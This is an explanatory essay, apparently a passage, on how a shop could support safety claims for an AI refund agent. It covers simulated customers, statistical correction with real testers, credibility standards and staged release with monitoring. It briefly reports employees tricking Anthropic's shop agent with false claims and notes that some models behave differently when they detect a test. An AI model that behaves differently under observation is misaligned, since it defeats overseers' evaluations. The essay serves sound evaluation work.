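| Lied about a vote | Customers who make false claims about the business |
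| Lost interest in bargaining after some months | Novelty that wears off |

Testers could have added haggling and price comparison to a simulation before the shop opened, since both are common, but they probably would not have thought of onion contracts. Anthropic concludes that simulations "only get you so far" and says the project exposed it to a wide variety of unexpected situations.

Anthropic's employees were unusual customers because they knew a lot about AI and were having fun. Their tricks show what the agent would fall for, but not how many ordinary customers would try them. The refund shop's customers might be less inventive, but they would have more reason to persist if they could keep the money.

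Between the two phases, Anthropic could have run a version of Deployment Simulation by replaying the first phase's Slack messages to Sonnet 4.5 and counting how often it still gave a discount. That might have predicted much of the fall in discounts. The replay would not have included the gold bars or the false vote, because customers came up with them later, after they tired of asking for discounts.

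## What a safety claim can rest on

The refund shop's testers won't think of every trick, just as nobody at Anthropic would have planned for onion contracts. The testers can still make useful claims about their agent before release, as long as the evidence supports each claim. A safety claim states a limit on harm for a specific use and population, and gives the evidence for that limit. The table lists four claims the shop might want to make, from weakest to strongest. The first sets no limit on harm, but it is often the most useful result of a simulation.

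| Claim | Evidence it needs | What simulation alone leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| This failure can happen | One run that someone can repeat with the real agent | How often it will happen |
| Agent A is safer than agent B | Both agents on the same tasks, some of them with real people | Whether the simulator's errors are the same for both |
| The failure rate is about x | A random sample of tasks done by real people | How far simulated customers differ from real ones |
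| No reaction will push harm above x | A limit that holds whatever customers do | Reactions that nobody thought to simulate |

Simulation is nearly enough to support the first claim, since an employee can confirm the failure by sending the simulated customer's messages to the real agent. The shop can keep the conversation and rerun it on every later version of the agent. If a version refuses the customer's claim, it no longer fails in that conversation, but other conversations may still lead to the same failure.

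### Comparing two agents

The second claim can be wrong if the simulator's errors affect the two agents differently. If simulated customers miss half of each agent's failures, the better agent still comes out ahead. But suppose both agents wrongly pay 5% of the time. Agent A tends to give in to long, rambling stories, which simulated customers rarely write, so its simulated failure rate is 4%. Agent B tends to give in to polite persistence, which simulated customers overdo, so its simulated failure rate is 6%. A appears to make a third fewer mistakes than B, even though the simulator's average error across the two agents is zero.

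*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in behavioural research. Researchers often show that simulated answers match human ones in one setting, then rely on simulated answers alone in a related setting. The paper calls this heuristic validation and argues that it can't rule out bias. Even small errors distort a comparison if they differ between the groups being compared. The paper cites work by Egami and colleagues in which a model's labels were 90% accurate, but an analysis that used them was off by about 30%. The analysis's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

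The test scenarios must also be absent from the model's training data, or its success on them may not carry over to new ones. The τ-bench tasks have been public since 2024, so a simulator that behaves realistically on them may do worse on the shop's own tasks.

Simulations also tend to show differences that don't appear in people. Hullman and colleagues report that in a large set of repeated psychology experiments, language models produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. A shop that compares two equally safe agents in simulation could therefore easily conclude that one is safer.

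Hullman and colleagues see more promise in using simulation to decide what to try with people, but warn that simulated rankings are less precise than they appear. In one set of experiments they cite, simulation got the direction of ten of twelve effects right, and the two it got wrong were among the smaller ones. The shop could simulate ten versions of its agent, treat those with similar scores as tied, and try the best few with real customers. Even then, it could call the winner safer only for customers who don't yet know how the agent behaves. The poker programs that nearly tied with each other lost heavily to an opponent that knew their strategy.

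### Correcting a simulated failure rate

The shop needs a number for the third claim. The worst-case limit on the transfer gap is far too loose to provide one, so the shop has to measure the gap with real people. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to combine a small set of real measurements with a large set of a model's predictions. The resulting confidence interval is valid however bad the model is, but a better model makes it narrower.

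Suppose the shop runs 20,000 simulated conversations, and 4.0% of them end in a wrong refund. It then draws 400 tasks at random from the same mix and has a real person and a simulated customer do each one.

| | Wrong refund in simulation | No wrong refund in simulation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refund with a person | 12 | 14 | 26 |
| No wrong refund with a person | 6 | 368 | 374 |
| Total | 18 | 382 | 400 |

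The calculation goes like this:

1. On the 400 tasks, the failure rate is 26/400 = 6.5% with people and 18/400 = 4.5% in simulation. The simulation is 2.0 percentage points too low.
2. Adding 2.0 points to the 4.0% from the large simulation gives a corrected rate of 6.0%.
3. The correction is itself uncertain. It is the average of 400 differences, of which 14 are +1, six are −1 and the rest are 0. Their variance is 20/400 − 0.02² = 0.0496.
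4. The standard error is √(0.0496/400 + 0.04 × 0.96/20,000), or 1.12 points. The second term, from the 20,000 runs, is tiny.
5. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 3.8% to 8.2%.

| Evidence | Failure rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation alone | 4.0% | 3.7–4.3% |
| People alone | 6.5% | 4.1–8.9% |
| Both combined | 6.0% | 3.8–8.2% |

The simulation alone gives by far the narrowest interval, but only because the calculation ignores the difference between simulated and real customers.

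### Twenty thousand runs or eighty more people

The combined interval is only slightly narrower than the one from people alone. The 20,000 simulated conversations improve precision as much as adding about 80 people to the shop's original 400 would. An unlimited number of simulated conversations would be equivalent to adding about 90, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 400 paired tasks.

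The gain depends on how often the same tasks fail with people and in simulation. In the example, 12 tasks failed in both. If fewer than ten had, the corrected interval would have been wider than the one from people alone, even with the same totals of 26 and 18. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this weakness by giving the simulation a weight, λ:

corrected rate = human rate − λ × (simulated rate on the 400 tasks − simulated rate on the 20,000)

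With λ = 1, this is the calculation above: 6.5% − (4.5% − 4.0%) = 6.0%. With λ = 0, the simulation has no effect. The method uses the value that gives the narrowest interval, here about 0.62. The corrected rate becomes 6.2%, with an interval of 4.1% to 8.2%, and the simulation now narrows the interval about as much as 150 extra people would.

In practice, simulations have added less precision. Hullman and colleagues describe an experiment on moral dilemmas in which Broska and colleagues combined 10,000 human decisions with 100,000 simulated ones. The result was at most as precise as one from 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13%. In two large social surveys, the gain was up to 14%.

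Any number of simulated runs can raise the effective size of a human sample to at most 1/(1 − r²) times its actual size, where r is the correlation between human and simulated results on the same tasks. In the example, r is 0.53, so 400 people count as at most about 556. The digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested had a correlation of 0.20 with their human counterparts, which would add at most about 17 people to 400. Doubling the effective size would require a correlation of about 0.71.

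Hullman and colleagues suggest that researchers ask whether they would be just as happy with the human data alone. If recruiting a participant costs the shop $10, 80 extra people cost $800, which may be less than the cost of running and checking 20,000 simulated conversations. Simulation is more likely to be worthwhile when each human test is very expensive.

Huang and colleagues address a different problem, estimating how many respondents a model is worth from people's answers to earlier questions and not to the new one. To get a 95% interval, their method accepts a number of simulated answers only if the resulting intervals miss the human result on at most 2.5% of the earlier questions. This limit is half the usual 5% because the human results are themselves samples and can hide some of the misses. With fewer than 40 earlier questions, a single miss exceeds the limit. For the shop, each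 earlier question would be an earlier agent or refund policy, and few shops have tried 40.

Even a good score would not help the shop much. On opinion questions, GPT-4o's simulated answers were about as informative as answers from 58 people. With a sample of 58, a measured failure rate of 6% has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to 12%.

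### What the correction does not cover

The method depends on a few conditions. The 400 tasks must be a random sample of the mix in the large simulation, so the shop can't choose the ones it finds interesting. It also can't train its simulator on those 400 conversations and then use them to measure the simulator's error. And if 40 participants do ten tasks each, the interval is too narrow, because each person's conversations resemble one another.

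The corrected rate also describes the agent only at the time it was measured. Suppose 20% of the 400 tasks involve a false claim and the agent pays 30% of those, which gives the rate of 6%. Six months later, customers have learned which stories work, and the agent pays 60% of false claims. The rate is now 12%, outside the interval of 3.8% to 8.2%. Testing with more participants before release would only have narrowed the interval around 6%.

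The shop could repeat the test every month with new participants who have read the latest tips. That would show how easily people who know the tricks can use them, but not how many customers know them.

### A limit that holds whatever customers do

No number of runs can establish the fourth claim, that no reaction will push harm above x, because a better search for the most damaging customer might find something worse. This claim has to rest on a built-in limit, such as the $5,000 monthly cap on refunds without a photo.

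Such a limit has to include everything of value that the agent can give away. When Claudius's shop in San Francisco cut back on discounts and free items, refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Similarly, if the refund agent can also send replacement parcels or give store credit, customers who can't get cash will ask for those.

A cap can also harm honest customers. The software can't distinguish honest claims from false ones, so both draw on the $5,000. If dishonest customers use it up by the tenth of the month, honest customers who threw away a broken vase have to wait for a clerk. The shop needs enough clerks to handle these claims, and a second limit on how long customers wait.

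### Credibility for a stated use

For decades, engineers have had to decide when a simulation is good enough to rely on. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a standard on this for medical devices, formerly called V&V 40 and now VVUQ 40. According to ASME's *VVUQ Standards Portfolio* (2026), a model needs more credibility when a decision relies on it more heavily and when a wrong decision would have worse consequences. The standard doesn't set a general pass mark, and the same model can be credible enough for one use but not for another.

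*Recommendations for finite element modelling of nickel-titanium stents* lists the steps, which the refund shop could follow like this:

1. State the question. The shop wants to know which of five versions of its agent to try in one city.
2. State the context of use, meaning the exact role of the simulation in answering the question. Here it reduces five versions to two, and a test with real people decides between those two.
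3. Assess the risk of relying on the model. The simulation has a moderate influence on the choice, and a wrong choice would cost little because the payment cap stays in place.
4. Set the standard of evidence to match that risk, then check the software, compare the simulation with real results, and ask whether those results are relevant to the planned use.

If the shop wanted to use the same simulation to justify removing the payment cap, the simulation's influence on the decision and the consequences of an error would both be much greater. The shop would need much stronger evidence, even though the simulation had not changed.

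ASME's *An Example of Assessing Computational Model Credibility* (2026) describes a modest use of a model, which simulates a fatigue test on a tibial tray, part of an artificial knee, to identify the worst-case size for testing. The shop could likewise use simulated customers to find the hardest kinds of claim, then test those with real people.

Some medical simulations are closer to the refund shop's because they include simulated patients. *Credibility Evidence for Computational Patient Models* applies the ASME framework to critical-care devices that measure a patient's condition and adjust the treatment automatically. As in a reactive test, the device and the patient's body respond to each other. Engineers can expect a well-tested model of the body to stay accurate after the device goes on sale, because a body doesn't respond differently when people share information about how the device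 works. The shop can't expect the same of its simulated customers, because real customers can learn from each other how the agent works and change their behavior.

### The UN rules on automated driving

Automated cars raise the same question on a larger scale. The United Nations agreed on rules for them in 2026, through the vehicle forum hosted by its Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). There are two texts because countries belong to different treaties. UNECE's *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) records that one committee adopted a new UN Regulation in June and another established a Global Technical Regulation.

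UN Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. Under a formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, countries have six months to object, and the regulation will take effect at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of them do. The earliest date is therefore the end of January 2027, although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that the rules would take effect in about a month. Countries can also write the Global Technical Regulation into their own laws, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains. Officials are still working out how to apply both texts and, according to GlobalAutoRegs, held a first workshop on this on 15 October.

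Under these rules, an automated car must drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. The manufacturer must submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the car poses no unreasonable risk. It must also show that its simulations and other tests are credible. After release, it must monitor the cars and report on them. UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records that the drafts relied more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks.

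UN Regulation No. 171, an older rule for systems that assist a human driver but don't replace one, includes detailed guidance on simulation and is published on EUR-Lex. Its "open-loop" and "closed-loop" tests correspond to replay tests and reactive tests, respectively. A manufacturer rates each simulation tool's influence on the product and the consequences of a wrong decision, both on a four-step scale from negligible to significant. Together, the two ratings determine whether the tool needs a full credibility assessment.

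Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, supported much of the draft but warned US regulators that a safety case could become a paperwork exercise if only the manufacturer judges it. It asked for independent assessment and for companies to report miles driven as well as crashes, because a crash count means little without the mileage. The shop likewise needs to count claims as well as wrong refunds, because 50 wrong refunds in 500 claims is a much worse result than 50 in 5,000.

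### What carries over to simulated people

Much of the guidance for driving simulations would also work for simulated customers. Under that guidance, manufacturers should find out which inputs affect the results most, compare different ways of modelling the same thing where possible, and add a safety margin that reflects the remaining uncertainty. The shop could base its margin on how much the result changes when it swaps the language model or varies how customers share tips. If the simulated failure rate then ranges from 3% to 9%, the shop should report that range rather than 6% alone.

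The guidance also says that manufacturers should be able to rerun a simulation that involves randomness and get exactly the same result. A company that rents its simulator's language model may be unable to do this, because the supplier can change or withdraw the model. It should at least save every conversation and record which model version and instructions produced it.

Checking the simulation against reality is harder to carry over to simulated people. A manufacturer can drive a car around a test track and compare its braking distance with the simulated one, and the brakes will work the same way next year. ASME's *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025) tells engineers to ask whether the conditions in which they checked a model are relevant enough to those of actual use. For simulated customers, the answer can change after release because real customers change, so a successful comparison with real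 people should be treated as valid only until a set date.

The shop can also make a weaker claim when its simulated people are too alike. Wu and colleagues recommend claiming only broad patterns in how a group behaves. The shop could say that false claims spread faster when customers can talk to each other, but not that they will reach 8% by June.

### A claim for the refund agent

The table shows a claim that the shop could make and defend. All of the figures are invented.

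| Part of the claim | Wording |
|---|---|
| Use | The agent decides claims of up to $50 for broken items. Clerks decide all others. |
| Population | Customers in one city whose accounts are at least six months old, including those who use AI assistants. They make about 1,000 claims a month. |
| Period | Three months from release, or until anyone changes the agent's model, instructions or tools. |
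| Limits | The agent pays a false claim in at most 10% of conversations. Everything it gives away without a photo is worth at most $5,000 a month. |
| Assumed reactions | Customers share tips and copy each other's wording. At most 20% of conversations contain a false claim, and the agent pays at most half of those. |
| Adversarial search | A trained language model and ten paid testers each spent two weeks trying to get false claims paid. After the final repairs, no method they found worked more than half the time. |

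The two limits rest on different evidence. The $5,000 limit holds because the payment software enforces it, so the shop has to test that software thoroughly. The 10% limit is the product of two assumed figures, 20% and 50%, and it fails if either is wrong. The corrected test result of 6% supports the 10% limit only for customers who don't yet know the agent.

The search supports the assumption that the agent pays at most half of false claims. The shop could make the search more realistic by letting the testers keep the refunds they get. It should also publish which methods they tried, such as new wordings, fake photos and shared accounts, so that others can see which ones they missed. The agent should not be able to tell these conversations from real ones, since some models behave differently when they detect a test.

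The weakest part is the assumption that at most 20% of conversations contain a false claim, which no search can test. The shop might base it on its worst experience so far, such as the month when a discount code leaked. The figure is still a guess, so the shop needs to watch for signs that it is wrong.

### Staged release and monitoring

The shop starts in one city and waits three months for tips to spread. It then moves to a larger region only if the share of false claims has stopped rising, because a low but growing share suggests that customers are still learning.

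A staged release can itself lead people to act strategically. Someone who finds a loophole during the trial may wait to exploit it until the agent serves the whole country and the payment cap is higher. The shop should therefore raise the cap gradually and restart monitoring at each stage.

Monitoring is harder than counting failures in a simulation, where the tester knows which customers are lying. After release, the shop can't see whether a vase arrived broken. The shop can choose some conversations at random each month and, where the agent paid, ask the customer to send the item back at the shop's expense. Some customers will have thrown it away, so the shop has to decide in advance how to count them. It should also keep the selection secret until after the payment, or dishonest customers will avoid the checks.

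Suppose the shop checks 200 conversations a month and withdraws the agent if it finds a certain number of wrong refunds. The table shows the approximate chance of withdrawal in any one month for two thresholds.

| True rate of wrong refunds | Withdraw at 15 | Withdraw at 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 22% | 2% |
| 10% | 91% | 53% |
| 12% | 98% | 84% |

A threshold of 20 out of 200, which equals the 10% limit, would miss a true rate of 10% almost half the time. A threshold of 15 would catch most such cases, but the shop would also withdraw an agent with a true rate of 6% about once every five months. The shop has to choose between these errors before release, when it isn't yet under pressure to keep the agent running.

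The trial should also end if someone publishes a method of fooling the agent that works more than half the time, or if false claims exceed 20% of the conversations checked, because the assumptions behind the safety claim would no longer hold. The shop would then send all claims without a photo to its clerks. It couldn't just repair the agent and restart with the old forecast, because the city's customers would know the agent could be fooled and might try harder.

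### The objection that release becomes the test

A critic could say that this plan gives up on establishing safety before release. The shop releases an agent without knowing how customers will react, and one city's customers bear the risk. Monitoring detects harm only after it has happened. A company under commercial pressure could also call any release a "stage" and put off the difficult tests.

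The shop can reply that it still does everything that advance evidence allows. Before any customer uses the agent, the shop has repaired the faults it found, measured the failure rate with real people, and limited the money it can lose. It can't reliably forecast what customers will learn over the following months. Simulations have made good forecasts of that kind only in much simpler settings, such as the common-resource game. Delaying the release to run more simulations wouldn't supply the missing data, which are about customers who have already used this agent.

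The critic's worry about commercial pressure is still a good reason to have someone outside the company approve the thresholds and see the monthly results, as Consumer Reports wants for automated cars.

The reply also depends on the harm being small and reversible. The shop can afford to lose $5,000, and it can apologise to an honest customer and pay a few days late, but an automated car can kill someone in its first week. The UN rules therefore require manufacturers to provide evidence before release as well as monitoring afterwards. For an agent that prescribes medicine, the equivalent of the payment cap might be a doctor who approves every prescription. If a developer can't find a limit that works from the first day, it shouldn't release the agent for that use, however well the agent did in simulation.
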